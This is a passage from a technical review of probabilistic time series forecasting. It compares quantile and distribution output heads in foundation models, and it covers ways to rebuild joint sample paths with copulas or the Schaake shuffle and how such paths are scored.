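Choosing what to forecast, such as daily demand or the weekly total, is separate from choosing between quantiles and a full distribution. A forecaster can fit a full distribution to weekly totals and read from it any quantile, the expected shortfall or the effect of a change in costs. For stocking a fixed seven-day period, a single quantile of the total is more useful than seven perfect daily densities if the dependence between days is unknown.

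### Six forecasting tasks

Perez-Diaz and colleagues studied more generally which forecasts suffice for which tasks. They distinguish single-number forecasts, lists of quantiles, parametric distributions for each period, and ensembles of sample paths. The table summarises their six tasks. Its last column covers quantile lists and full distributions that the model gives separately for each period.

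| Task | Example | Are separate forecasts for each period enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Interval for each period | Furnace temperature at each minute | Yes, if the list covers the levels needed |
| Band for a whole path | A range that contains computer load throughout the next 24 hours | Only for a cautious, wide band |
| Probability of an event | A loss above 5% over a week | Not if the event depends on several periods |
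| Crossing a threshold | When vibration will first pass a safety limit | No |
| Total over several periods | Demand during a holiday week | For the mean, but not for a quantile |
| Scenarios | Possible passenger loads on a metro line | No |

Their impossibility result explains the last column. If two or more periods have given continuous distributions, at least two joint distributions match them but give different probabilities to events that depend on the whole path. The proof compares perfect positive with perfect negative dependence.

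Suppose vibration in a machine has a 10% chance of exceeding the safety limit on each of the next seven days. The probability that it exceeds the limit at least once is 10% if it does so on all seven days or none, 52% if the days are independent, and 70% if it never exceeds the limit on more than one day. An engineer deciding whether to stop the machine now would want to know which of these is right. More detailed daily distributions would not help, because the 10% figures are already exact.

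Independence is an especially poor assumption for long runs. If pollution has a 20% chance of exceeding the legal limit on each of four days, the probability that it exceeds the limit on all four is 0.16% under independence and 20% under perfect dependence. High-pollution days tend to follow each other, so the true probability is probably well above 0.16%.

Sometimes a forecaster can use a conservative bound instead of modelling the dependence between hours. A 24-hour band has at least 95% coverage if each hour's interval misses with probability at most 0.05/24, or about 0.2%. With normal distributions, each interval then extends 3.08 standard deviations either side of the mean, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary 95% interval. This method requires quantiles at levels of about 0.001 and 0.999, far outside the range that deciles cover.

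The score used for testing also has to match the task. Pinball loss or CRPS averaged over separate periods does not change if the forecaster gets the dependence between periods wrong. Perez-Diaz and colleagues recommend scores for whole paths, such as the energy score, which extends the CRPS by replacing distances between numbers with distances between paths. Their advice is less consistent for totals, where they recommend scores for single periods. That is reasonable for the expected total, but a forecaster who needs the total's 0.95 quantile should compute the pinball loss on the totals.

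They also classified 53 forecasting models, most of them time series foundation models, which forecast new series without retraining. By their count, 28 produce single numbers, seven produce lists of quantiles, seven produce parametric distributions and 11 produce sample paths. The last figure probably understates how many can produce paths. They classify DeepAR as parametric, for example, but it can simulate a path by drawing a value for one day and using it as an input for the next.

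Sample paths take more computation than direct quantile forecasts. Amazon's original Chronos model produced sample paths, but its successors, Chronos-Bolt and Chronos-2, output quantiles, and Amazon reports that they are more accurate and much faster. A quantile read from simulated paths also has sampling error. For the total of seven independent days, the 0.95 quantile has a standard error of about 11 loaves with 100 paths and 3.5 with 1,000. A forecaster who only needs intervals for single days gains little from the extra computation.

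## Controlled experiments: one forecasting model with different outputs

Amazon switched from sample paths to quantiles between Chronos and Chronos-Bolt, but it also changed how many future steps the network predicts at once, so either change could have caused the gain in accuracy. A controlled experiment changes only the output head and the loss used to train it, and keeps the training data and the rest of the network, called the backbone, the same. The output head is the last layer, which turns the network's internal state into quantiles or the parameters of a distribution.

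### Swapping the heads of five foundation models

Adler, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran this experiment on five time series foundation models: Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong. All five come with quantile heads. The researchers ran a large set of training series through each backbone, stored the internal states, and trained new heads on them. The series came from TSMixup, a method that makes artificial series by taking weighted averages of real ones. They compared four heads:

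- nine quantiles, at levels 0.1 to 0.9
- a normal distribution
- a Student-t distribution, which is bell-shaped like the normal but can have heavier tails
- a mixture of a normal, a Student-t, a log-normal and a Laplace distribution

The retrained quantile heads forecast as well as the originals, so the retraining itself seems to have done little harm.

The test data were hourly counts of online reviews, daily shop sales, glucose readings, heart rates, daily crime reports in New York and monthly patent counts. Each forecast covered 64 steps. If $\hat p_\tau$ is the share of outcomes at or below the forecast quantile at level $\tau$, the calibration error is

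$$\frac19\sum_{\tau=0.1}^{0.9}\left|\tau-\hat p_\tau\right| .$$

The first measure is 0 for perfect calibration and 0.5 if every outcome falls on the same side of all nine quantiles. The second is the average of stated coverage minus actual coverage over the central 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals. It is positive for overconfident forecasts, whose intervals are too narrow, and negative for underconfident ones.

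With their original heads, the five models had calibration errors between 0.012 and 0.077 on five of the data sets, and between 0.154 and 0.259 on the patent counts. When Adler and colleagues swapped the heads, the quantile, Student-t and mixture heads had very similar errors on all six data sets. Two other mixtures, one of five normal distributions and one of five Student-t distributions, did about as well. The normal head was consistently underconfident and usually had the largest calibration error. The choice of head hardly affected the accuracy of the median.

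Adler and colleagues suspect that the normal distribution is not flexible enough. Heavy tails would explain the underconfidence. Suppose outcomes follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a standard deviation of 1.73. A normal distribution fitted by maximum likelihood has the same standard deviation in large samples, but a few very large outcomes account for much of it. The normal's 0.9 quantile is then 2.22, while the true value is 1.64, and 94% of outcomes fall at or below 2.22. The normal's calibration error is 0.058, and the coverage of its intervals is 13 percentage points too high on average.

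Further into the tails, the same normal distribution is too narrow. Its 0.999 quantile is 5.35, about half the true value of 10.21, and outcomes exceed it more than six times as often as they should. The experiment could not detect such errors because it scored only levels 0.1 to 0.9. An appendix on tail probabilities adds little evidence, since it uses only levels 0.1 and 0.9 and compares models that keep their original heads. Adler and colleagues recommend testing levels such as 0.001 and 0.999 in future work.

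The backbones had also been trained with quantile heads, so their internal states may have favoured those heads. That makes the tie a good result for the Student-t and mixture heads. But training a new head on a fixed backbone is much easier than training the whole network, so the experiment provides little evidence about which loss is more stable in full training.

Equal calibration doesn't guarantee equally useful forecasts either, as the "climatological" forecaster in the artificial weather system showed. On the glucose data, ARIMA, a classical statistical model, had a slightly lower pinball loss than any of the foundation models, even though its calibration error was 0.141 and theirs were between 0.031 and 0.050. Two heads with the same calibration error could likewise differ in pinball loss, although a large difference is less likely because their medians are similarly accurate.

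Adler and colleagues also trained N-BEATS, a neural network without general pretraining, with both a normal distribution and quantile loss. They chose the version with the lower pinball loss on the training data. This was the quantile version on every data set, but that version was trained to minimise pinball loss directly. On new data, the calibration error of N-BEATS ranged from 0.061 to 0.242, so training on pinball loss did not ensure good calibration.

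### Sampling paths or branching on quantiles

Many foundation models predict only a limited number of steps at once. To forecast further ahead, they have to treat their own forecasts as observations. Feeding back only the median ignores the uncertainty in the earlier forecasts. Adler and colleagues compared two alternatives to this over 256 steps, using Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM and Moirai 2.0 on four of the data sets.

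For sampled paths, they fed values drawn from the forecast back into the model, repeated this 100 times, and read the quantiles from the resulting paths. Branching instead makes nine copies of the history and extends each with a different forecast quantile. The model then forecasts nine quantiles from each copy, which gives 81 values for each future step. Taking quantiles of these values reduces them to nine.

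Sampled paths were generally better calibrated than branching when the model predicted the same number of steps at once. Both methods were overconfident, especially when the model predicted fewer steps at a time. With 16 or 32 steps at a time, the coverage of branching's intervals was often more than 15 percentage points too low on average. TiRex and YingLong, which can forecast all 256 steps without feeding anything back, tended to be better calibrated than either method.

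Branching can understate uncertainty. Suppose demand for loaves changes each day by a normally distributed amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 10, and a model that forecasts one day at a time gets tomorrow's quantiles exactly right. For the day after, the true 0.9 quantile is 18.1 loaves above today's demand, but branching gives 13.7, which demand exceeds 17% of the time. The nine branches never start above tomorrow's 0.9 quantile or below its 0.1 quantile, so the method leaves out the most extreme fifth of tomorrow's outcomes. Sampling from nine quantiles can be overconfident for a similar reason, because it requires an assumption about the tails.

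The sampled paths in this test came from quantile heads, with linear interpolation between the quantiles. The result favours sampling over branching, but it doesn't show whether a Student-t or mixture head would give better paths.

### Choosing the family for financial returns

He and Zhang (2026), in *Heads, Not Backbones*, combined each of four backbones with each of three heads to forecast monthly returns on the S&P 500 share index, using data from 1871 to 2023. The point head predicts a single number, which they turned into a distribution by adding normal errors with the same spread as the training errors. The normal head predicts a mean and a standard deviation, so the spread can change from month to month. The third head predicts a mixture of four normal distributions. They trained each combination on five successively longer stretches of history, with three random starting points and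 four forecast horizons, for 720 training runs.

The table gives the percentage improvement in CRPS over one of the backbones, TimesNet, with a point head, averaged over the four backbones.

| Head | 1 month ahead | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point | −0.33 | −0.05 | 0.05 | −0.04 |
| Normal | 1.98 | 1.35 | 1.03 | 0.38 |
| Mixture of four normals | 4.50 | 3.43 | 3.25 | 3.20 |

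Replacing a point head with a normal head improved CRPS by about 1.3 percentage points, averaged over all horizons, and replacing the normal head with a mixture head improved it by another 2.4. The choice of backbone changed CRPS by less than one percentage point with point heads but mattered more with normal or mixture heads, where the gap between the best and worst backbone reached five points in one case. Squared error was indistinguishable across the combinations, so the better heads improved the distribution around the forecast but not its centre.

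The mixture helped most in some volatile periods. During the stagflation of the 1970s, it improved the 12-month forecasts by 13.9% compared with the normal head. But it made the one-month forecasts 5.3% worse in the 2008 financial crisis. The 90% intervals covered 96% of outcomes with the point heads, 88–96% with the normal heads and 88–93% with the mixtures.

He and Zhang call their results suggestive, and their significance tests compare averages over only five test periods. For the best combination one month ahead, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement runs from −2.3% to 3.9%, although the simple average of the improvement is 6.4%. The ranking of the output heads reversed when they repeated the experiment on daily Treasury yields and the euro–dollar exchange rate.

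The experiment has no quantile head, so it can't show whether direct quantile forecasting would have done better. Like the results of Adler and colleagues, it supports the narrower conclusion that a single normal distribution can be a poor choice for a distribution head. A comparison between a quantile head and a normal head therefore tests the normal assumption as much as distribution forecasting.

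### Why Moirai and Toto dropped their mixtures

Salesforce's Moirai 1.0 and Datadog's Toto 1.0 both output a mixture of distributions and are trained on the log score. Their successors output nine quantiles, at levels 0.1 to 0.9, and are trained on pinball loss. *Moirai 2.0* (Liu, Aksu and colleagues, 2025) gives three training-related reasons for the change: the predicted variance can collapse towards zero, it can explode, and outliers can make the gradients unstable.

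The training algorithm uses gradients, the slopes of the loss function, to calculate each adjustment to the network. For a normal forecast, the slope of the log score with respect to the mean is $(\mu-y)/\sigma^2$. If the predicted standard deviation is 0.1 and the outcome is 1 above the predicted mean, the slope is −100, so one outlier can outweigh the other observations in a training step. With a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom and a scale of 0.1, the same error gives a slope of −3.9. With pinball loss at level 0.9, the slope is −0.9 when the outcome is above the forecast and 0.1 when it is below, regardless of the size of the error.

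Heavier tails do not prevent the variance from collapsing. If a spare part has no sales for months, a distribution centred on zero can keep improving its log score without limit by becoming narrower, which raises its density at zero. The possible gradients also become larger as the scale shrinks. A forecaster can set a minimum scale, but it has to suit every series in the training data. Pinball loss does not have this problem because it cannot fall below zero.

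Datadog had a similar experience. In *Toto 2.0*, Khwaja, Lettieri and colleagues (2026) report that their Student-t mixture worked well at Toto 1.0's size but caused problems when they trained larger models on broader data. It became numerically unstable when values inside the network were large, and it diverged when predictions approached zero. Toto 1.0 has 151 million parameters, and the largest Toto 2.0 model has 2.5 billion. Someone training a small model on one kind of data may not have these problems.

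The slope of pinball loss is the same for small and large errors, so it gives the direction of an adjustment but not its size. Khwaja and colleagues at Datadog argue that this makes AdamW, the usual optimisation algorithm for large networks, less effective, so they used NorMuon instead for most of the network's weights.

Toto 2.0 also differs from Toto 1.0 in its patch size (the number of time steps the network processes as one unit), training data, input scaling and how it learns to predict long horizons. A Toto 2.0 model with 22 million parameters outperformed Toto 1.0 on Datadog's own benchmark, but with so many changes, it is unclear how much of the gain came from the quantile head.

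The evidence from Moirai 2.0 is better because Liu and colleagues changed the model's design in stages and tested each version on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with 97 forecasting tasks. The next table shows the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) of the median and the CRPS. Both are relative to a simple forecast that repeats the last season, so a value below 1 is better than that forecast.

| Version | MASE | CRPS |
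|---|---|---|
| Moirai 1.0, small | 0.946 | 0.650 |
| New network design | 0.929 | 0.647 |
| New training data | 0.850 | 0.580 |
| Quantile loss instead of a mixture | 0.744 | 0.553 |
| Branching on quantiles | 0.736 | 0.533 |
| Random masking of the training data | 0.772 | 0.560 |
| Predicting several patches at once | 0.739 | 0.527 |
| Moirai 2.0, with a larger output layer | 0.728 | 0.516 |

Each row includes the changes above it. Replacing the mixture reduced MASE by 12% and CRPS by 5%. This was the largest improvement in MASE, but the new training data improved CRPS by more than twice as much. Quantile loss reduced CRPS by 0.027, compared with 0.020 for the branching method and 0.003 for the new network design. These results don't support the claim in Liu and colleagues' abstract that most of the gains came from the network design and branching.

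The new head may also have removed some sampling error. Moirai 1.0 typically draws 100 samples at each step and reads its quantiles from them. For a normal forecast that is otherwise perfect, reading quantiles from 100 samples raises the average pinball loss over the nine levels by about 1%. If the mixture version in the table used 100 samples, sampling error would explain only a small part of the improvement. The table has one result for each version, so it doesn't show how much the scores would vary between training runs.

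Speed is a weaker argument for quantile heads than it may appear. A network can output nine quantiles without sampling, but numerically inverting a mixture's CDF also gives its quantiles for a single period without sampling. Moirai 2.0 is about twice as fast as the largest version of Moirai 1.0, but it is thirty times smaller. Toto 2.0 can forecast 1,024 steps in one pass through the network, while Toto 1.0 needs up to 16. That gain comes from a new training method, which teaches the network to fill in long gaps and could also be used with a distribution head.

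### Whether the benchmark favours quantile heads

*Revisiting the Generic Transformer* (Wen, Gifford and colleagues, 2026) explains that GIFT-Eval's "CRPS" is an average of pinball losses at a finite list of levels. A model trained on pinball loss at levels 0.1 to 0.9 is therefore trained on almost the same quantity that the benchmark measures. This could give quantile heads an unfair advantage over models trained on the log score.

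The table shows how large this advantage might be for the Student-t outcomes from earlier. It compares two forecasters with unlimited data who both assume a normal distribution centred on zero. One fits the standard deviation by maximum likelihood, and the other by minimising the total pinball loss at the nine levels.

| | True distribution | Normal, fitted by likelihood | Normal, fitted by pinball loss |
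|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.73 | 1.73 | 1.20 |
| Average pinball loss above the minimum | 0% | 2.7% | 0.05% |
| 0.9 quantile | 1.64 | 2.22 | 1.54 |
| 0.99 quantile | 4.54 | 4.03 | 2.79 |
| 0.999 quantile | 10.21 | 5.35 | 3.71 |

The two forecasters use the same distribution family and the same data, so the 2.7% difference comes entirely from the training loss. This difference is more than half as large as the improvement in CRPS when Moirai switched to quantile loss. Moirai's mixture was more flexible than a single normal distribution, so the training loss probably had a smaller effect there. The forecaster with the better benchmark score has worse 0.99 and 0.999 quantiles, which a benchmark limited to levels 0.1 to 0.9 would not measure.

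The objection is weaker if the assumed family is right, because a distribution head that learns the true distribution gets the best possible expected score whatever loss it trained on. For a bakery whose costs correspond to one of the scored levels, training on pinball loss at that level helps in practice as well as on the benchmark. The mismatch matters for users who need quantiles beyond the scored range or calculations that depend on the tail.

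Wen and colleagues' results also suggest that training on the exact levels to be scored isn't important. They trained the same network with 9, 21 and 99 quantiles and scored all three versions at levels 0.1 to 0.9. The CRPS was 0.482, 0.481 and 0.480, respectively. The nine-quantile model had no advantage, although it had trained on exactly the scored levels. Because all three versions used pinball loss, the comparison doesn't test the effect of matching the loss to the score. It also doesn't show how accurate the additional quantiles were, because the test did not score them.

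Their comparison of complete models shows that a model trained on the log score can compete with a quantile model on a benchmark that uses pinball loss. Toto 1.0, which outputs a Student-t mixture, had a CRPS of 0.517 on GIFT-Eval, and Moirai 2.0, which outputs quantiles, had 0.516. On TIME, a newer benchmark built from data sets that earlier benchmarks rarely used, Toto 1.0 scored 0.576 and Moirai 2.0 scored 0.580. Toto 1.0 is about ten times larger and was trained on different data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the output head.

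### Bins and quantiles in models for tables

Foundation models for tables provide another test, because both kinds of head are in use. *TabPFN-3* still used bins in 2026 and, as described earlier, had a lower average pinball loss than *TabICLv2*, even though TabICLv2 trains on that loss. This suggests that matching the training loss to the score does not alone decide such comparisons.

*TabICLv2* reports lower squared error with the quantile head. Neither head trains on squared error, so the metric doesn't favor either one by matching its training loss. But squared error measures the accuracy of the mean, which is weak evidence of accuracy at the 0.9 quantile. The paper describes these experiments as preliminary and acknowledges that it tested the model's distribution forecasts only on toy data sets. It also tried a spline that represents the whole quantile function, but dropped it because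 it took more computation than separate quantiles for a similar squared error.

Izbicki and Rodrigues (2026), in *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression*, used a score that might be expected to favour bins. For a forecast density $\hat f$ and an outcome $y$, it is

$$\int \hat f(z)^2\,dz-2\hat f(y),$$

and lower is better. Like the log score, it depends on the density at the outcome, but a density close to zero there does not produce an enormous penalty. They compared TabPFN-2.5, which uses bins, with a version of TabICL that outputs quantiles, and with many other methods, on up to 39 data sets. The table gives the average rank of the two models among all the methods.

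| Training observations | Data sets | TabPFN-2.5 (bins) | TabICL (quantiles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39 | 2.3 | 7.0 |
| 1,000 | 39 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 20,000 | 16 | 2.7 | 2.9 |

The binned model did better at every size, but only slightly with at least 1,000 observations. Some of the difference may come from converting TabICL's quantiles to a density. Izbicki and Rodrigues had to join the quantiles into a CDF and differentiate it numerically, which magnifies small errors in the gaps between neighbouring quantiles. If two levels are 0.001 apart, halving the gap between their quantiles doubles the estimated density there, even if both quantiles are almost exactly right. A user who only needs the 0.9 quantile would not notice such an error.

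A comparison can avoid this conversion by reading both models' forecasts as quantile functions. *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (2026) does this and then divides the range of outcomes into 20 cells. TabICLv2 outputs 999 quantiles, about fifty times the number of cells, so the number of quantiles hardly limits the result.

The large gap with 50 observations may instead arise because TabICLv2's synthetic training tasks contained about 300 observations or more for the model to learn from. TabPFN-2.5 also differs from TabICL in its architecture and synthetic data. Isolating the effect of the output head would require training one of these networks twice, once with bins and once with quantiles, and scoring both versions on a density score and on pinball loss, including at levels such as 0.99 and 0.999.

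## Controlled experiments: rebuilding joint forecasts from separate quantiles

Most of the newer foundation models output quantiles for each period separately, and these do not determine the quantile of a total over several periods. A forecaster can try to add the missing dependence between periods without retraining the model, either by assuming a form for it (a copula) or by copying it from past data (the Schaake shuffle).

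### Drawing paths with a Gaussian copula

Schefzik, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting (2013), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Complex Simulation Models Using Ensemble Copula Coupling*, explain why this can work. By Sklar's theorem of 1959, any joint distribution consists of its marginal distributions and a copula that links them, so a forecaster can keep the marginals and choose the copula separately. The most common choice is the Gaussian copula, which borrows its dependence from the multivariate normal distribution but leaves each marginal in whatever shape the model gave it. Pinson, Papaefthymiou and colleagues (2009), in *From probabilistic forecasts to statistical scenarios of short-term wind power production*, used it in three steps:

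1. Draw a standard normal number for each future period, with chosen correlations between the numbers.
2. Turn each number into a quantile level with the standard normal CDF.
3. Read the value at that level from the forecast quantile function for that period.

Suppose the bakery's model gives nine quantiles for each of two days, taken from a normal distribution with mean 100 and standard deviation 20. The forecaster draws 1.2 and 0.4, which correspond to levels 0.885 and 0.655. Interpolating between the quantiles gives 124 and 108 loaves, so this path totals 232. The forecaster can repeat these steps to generate as many paths as needed, and each day's values still follow that day's forecast distribution.

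Pinson and colleagues estimated the correlations by applying the steps in reverse to past forecasts for a Danish wind farm. They found the level at which each outcome fell in its forecast distribution, converted the levels to normally distributed values, and measured how these moved together across forecast horizons. Hourly forecasts up to 43 hours ahead required 903 correlations. They updated the estimates with every new set of outcomes and gave older outcomes less and less weight, because the dependence changes over time. *Vine Copula VAR* (2026) notes that a forecaster can take the levels from the forecasts issued at the time or recompute them with a model fitted later to all the data. If the process is stable, both methods estimate the same copula, but only the first bases the dependence on the errors the forecaster actually made.

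In *Efficiently Generating Correlated Sample Paths from Multi-step Time Series Foundation Models*, Baron, Oreshkin and colleagues (2025) use a much simpler rule that needs no archive of forecasts. They set the correlation between periods $i$ and $j$ to $\rho^{|i-j|}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between neighbouring values in the series.

The correlation of a series with its own past can differ a lot from the correlation of forecast errors. The rule works well for the earlier example of drifting demand. With the right daily distributions and $\rho$ = 0.9, the copula gives the seven-day total a standard deviation of 12.1$\sigma$, close to the true 11.8$\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the daily change. But suppose demand grew steadily over the recorded period, with independent deviations from the trend. The raw series could have the same correlation of 0.9. If the deviations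 have a standard deviation of 20 loaves and mean demand for the week is 700, the copula would put the 0.95 quantile at 906 loaves, while the correct value is 787.

### The Schaake shuffle

*The Schaake shuffle* (Clark, Gangopadhyay and colleagues, 2004) introduced a method for rain and temperature forecasts that needs no formula for the dependence between periods. The forecaster takes as many values from each period's forecast as there are past examples, then arranges them in the same rank order as the past data.

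In the table, the bakery uses five past weeks. Each day's forecast is the same as before, and the five values are its quantiles at levels 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.

| Past week | Past demand, Monday and Tuesday | Ranks | Simulated demand | Simulated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92, 82 | 3, 2 | 100, 90 | 190 |
| 2 | 70, 78 | 1, 1 | 74, 74 | 148 |
| 3 | 118, 99 | 5, 4 | 126, 110 | 236 |
| 4 | 85, 90 | 2, 3 | 90, 100 | 190 |
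| 5 | 105, 110 | 4, 5 | 110, 126 | 236 |

The second week had the lowest demand on both days, so its path gets the lowest forecast value on both days. Past demand determines only the order of the values.

Schefzik and colleagues report great success with the method in weather and river forecasting, but note that the standard version ignores current conditions, so a calm week and a stormy one get the same dependence. *COBASE* (2025) describes one remedy, which is to copy only from past days with similar forecasts. Another is ensemble copula coupling, which copies the rank order from several runs of a weather model for the day being forecast. According to *Generative machine learning methods for multivariate ensemble post-processing* (2022), comparisons have often found that it performs about as well as the Schaake shuffle. A bakery has no physical model of its customers, so it would have to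 rely on past data.

### Scoring the dependence

Experiments on dependence mostly use two scores, both of which are better when lower. The Energy Score extends the CRPS to whole paths. If $X$ and $X'$ are independent paths drawn from the forecast and $y$ is the path that occurred, it is

$$\mathrm{ES}=\mathbb{E}\lVert X-y\rVert-\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert ,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the ordinary straight-line distance. The Variogram Score looks at differences between pairs of values:

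$$\mathrm{VS}=\sum_{i<j}\Big(|y_i-y_j|^{0.5}-\mathbb{E}|X_i-X_j|^{0.5}\Big)^2 .$$

If neighbouring days usually have similar demand but the simulated paths jump up and down, the expected differences between days are too large and the score rises.

The same mistake can change the two scores by very different amounts. Suppose demand on two days has a correlation of 0.5, and the bakery forecasts each day's distribution correctly but assumes the days are independent. Its expected Energy Score is 0.9% worse than a perfect forecast's, while its Variogram Score is 20% worse. If it stocks the forecast 0.95 quantile of total demand for both days, it runs out 9% of the time instead of 5%, and its pinball loss on the total is 5% worse. A percentage gain in either score therefore can't be used to measure the gain in the decision.

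According to *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019), Pinson and Tastu judged as early as 2013 that the Energy Score was poor at detecting wrong dependence. In *Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021), Alexander, Coulon and colleagues simulated data modelled on commodity prices, currencies and interest rates, and found that the Variogram Score with power 0.5 was better at telling good forecasts from bad ones. But adding 50 loaves to every day of every path leaves the Variogram Score unchanged, so it needs to be used with a second score that detects such shifts.

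### Changing only the dependence

In *Interweaving Marginals into Multivariate Sample Paths*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of dependence on 14 tasks, including electricity, weather, COVID-19 cases and economic data. Each task has several related series, called channels. They used the foundation models Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2 without retraining them. For every channel and period, they computed 100 values from the model's quantiles. All methods received the same values and differed only in how they combined them into 100 paths.

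The next table shows the percentage improvement over combining the values at random. The last two columns give the CRPS of the average and the maximum over all channels and periods, after rescaling the channels to comparable units.

| Dependence added | Energy Score | Variogram Score across channels | Variogram Score over time | CRPS of the average | CRPS of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
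| Over time | 2.7 | 0.0 | 21.6 | 10.3 | 24.6 |
| Across channels | 0.0 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| Both | 2.5 | 4.7 | 21.6 | 6.6 | 26.1 |
| Schaake shuffle | 1.8 | 3.9 | 20.1 | 5.8 | 21.3 |

The first three rows use Gaussian copulas. Dependence over time clearly matters. The gains in Energy Score are modest, but they are less discouraging than they look because that score is not very sensitive to dependence.

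The average is the closest measure here to a total. Adding dependence across channels seems to reduce the improvement in its CRPS from 10.3% to 6.6%, but the second figure depends heavily on one data set. With both kinds of dependence, the CRPS of the average nearly doubled on daily air-quality data, which had only three forecasts per model, but improved by a mean of 14.6% over the other 13 data sets.

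Estimating the correlation over time from each series worked little better than setting $\rho$ to 0.9 everywhere. The fixed value improved the Variogram Score over time by 20.3%, and the estimated values improved it by 21.5% on a slightly larger set of forecasts. The difference could be chance. A fixed value of 0.5 gave an improvement of only 7.3%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from assuming that high values tend to follow high values.

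The details mattered more across channels, where the estimated correlations beat randomly relabelled ones on 12 of the 14 data sets. However, on three data sets they made the channel score worse than assuming independence did, by up to 9.1%. All three had short histories of 73 to 164 observations, although the score improved on some data sets with equally short histories.

Choi and colleagues did not evaluate any downstream decision, such as how much stock to hold. Random combination is also a weak baseline, since few people who need a weekly total would knowingly treat the days as independent.

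### Copulas against step-by-step sampling

Baron and colleagues made a more demanding comparison with step-by-step sampling, which feeds each sampled value back into the model. They used TimesFM, TiRex and a small version of Chronos-Bolt on 16 sets of time series from forecasting competitions and tourism statistics, with ten paths per series.

The copula's paths had similar or better Variogram Scores than the step-by-step paths, and often a better CRPS, especially for distant periods. A copula cannot improve a marginal forecast, so the better CRPS must mean that the model forecasts distant periods more accurately directly than step by step. Baron and colleagues attribute this to compounding errors. On a series with a steady upward trend, some step-by-step paths stopped rising and others began to grow exponentially. Adler and colleagues found that models able to forecast a long horizon at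 once tended to be better calibrated, which fits this explanation.

The copula also needs much less computation. Generating ten 14-day paths step by step takes up to 140 runs of the model, while the copula needs only one. On daily series, the copula was 3.7 times as fast for Chronos-Bolt, 72 times as fast for TiRex and 100 times as fast for TimesFM. These models were trained to predict many periods at once, so the results are weaker evidence about networks such as DeepAR, which are trained for step-by-step use.

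### Using one forecast as the input to another

Sample paths are also useful when one forecast depends on another. For example, an electricity company may forecast temperature and then use that forecast to predict demand. If it uses only the median temperature, the demand forecast will not reflect the uncertainty in the temperature.

In *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence*, Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) tested five foundation models on three tasks: predicting electricity load from temperature, wind power from wind speed, and shop sales from customer numbers. They forecast the input series first, then forecast the target using either the median of the input forecast or 100 paths drawn with a Gaussian copula. With the 100 paths, they averaged the target's 100 CDFs and read its quantiles from the average. They also had each model forecast both series directly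 from their histories.

The table gives the actual coverage of 80% intervals for three of the 15 combinations of model and task, including those where the paths recovered the most and the least.

| Model and target | Direct forecast | Median input | 100 sampled paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3, wind power | 71.8% | 25.5% | 72.5% |
| Chronos-2, electricity load | 69.4% | 46.2% | 65.7% |
| CITRAS-FM, shop sales | 66.5% | 56.5% | 57.1% |

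The sampled paths typically recovered 77% of the lost coverage, leaving coverage 4.6 percentage points below the direct forecast's. They also had a lower quantile loss than the median input in all 15 cases. On wind power, the median input improved the accuracy of the point forecasts, so a company that checked only those would have missed the problem.

This is better evidence for passing on uncertainty than for using the copula. In every case, nine paths that each followed one forecast quantile through time had a quantile loss within 4% of the loss from the 100 sampled paths. Direct forecasting had a lower loss than the sampled paths in eight cases, a higher loss in six and the same loss in one, so the two-stage method had no general advantage.

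### Models that generate joint paths

A model can instead learn the dependence during training. *PathFM* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that starts with random noise for all future periods and channels and transforms it into a complete set of future values. Different noise gives a different path. The original network took ten steps to generate a path, and the developers trained a second version to do it in one. They then fine-tuned that version on the CRPS to improve its marginal forecasts.

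The larger PathFM model, with about 300 million parameters, came second for marginal accuracy on the fev-bench benchmark and third on TIME. It scored 0.474 on fev-bench, while Sundial, an earlier native path model, scored 0.334, so native path models no longer have to be much worse at ordinary quantiles. PathFM is still somewhat overconfident, since its 90% intervals covered 86.5% of outcomes even with 512 paths.

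Yao and colleagues also used 94 of the fev-bench tasks to build a benchmark for forecast paths. It combines six scores, including the CRPS of the total, the maximum and the time at which a series first passes a threshold. To produce paths from the two quantile models in the table, they used Baron and colleagues' copula with assumed tails. The marginal column covers all 100 fev-bench tasks, and higher scores are better in every column.

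| Model | Marginal accuracy | All path scores | Total | Maximum | First crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM-3 with copula | 0.490 | 0.545 | 0.559 | 0.486 | 0.617 |
| Chronos-2 with copula | 0.473 | 0.527 | 0.538 | 0.472 | 0.586 |
| PathFM, larger model | 0.474 | 0.546 | 0.548 | 0.523 | 0.592 |

The overall difference between PathFM and TimesFM-3 is not statistically significant. For totals, which matter most for stocking, the repaired quantiles scored higher. PathFM's clearest lead was on maxima, such as peak electricity load. PathFM's developers chose the benchmark, but they gave each rival the best repair they tested, so the comparison seems fair to the quantile models.

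TimesFM-3 started with better marginals, so comparing it with PathFM hides the value of learned dependence. Yao and colleagues therefore took PathFM's own values for each period and changed only how they were joined into paths. The original paths scored 0.552, paths rebuilt with the copula 0.532, and random combinations 0.467. The copula recovered about three quarters of the drop in score caused by random combination, and the remaining gap to the original paths was statistically significant.

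Learned dependence helped most when there was little history to estimate a correlation from. With 64 past observations, PathFM scored 0.434 and TimesFM-3 with the copula scored 0.403. With 8,192, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Yao and colleagues also tried five more elaborate ways of fitting the dependence over time, including a vine copula, which builds it from linked pairs of periods. All five scored lower than the simple rule.

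### What the repair assumes

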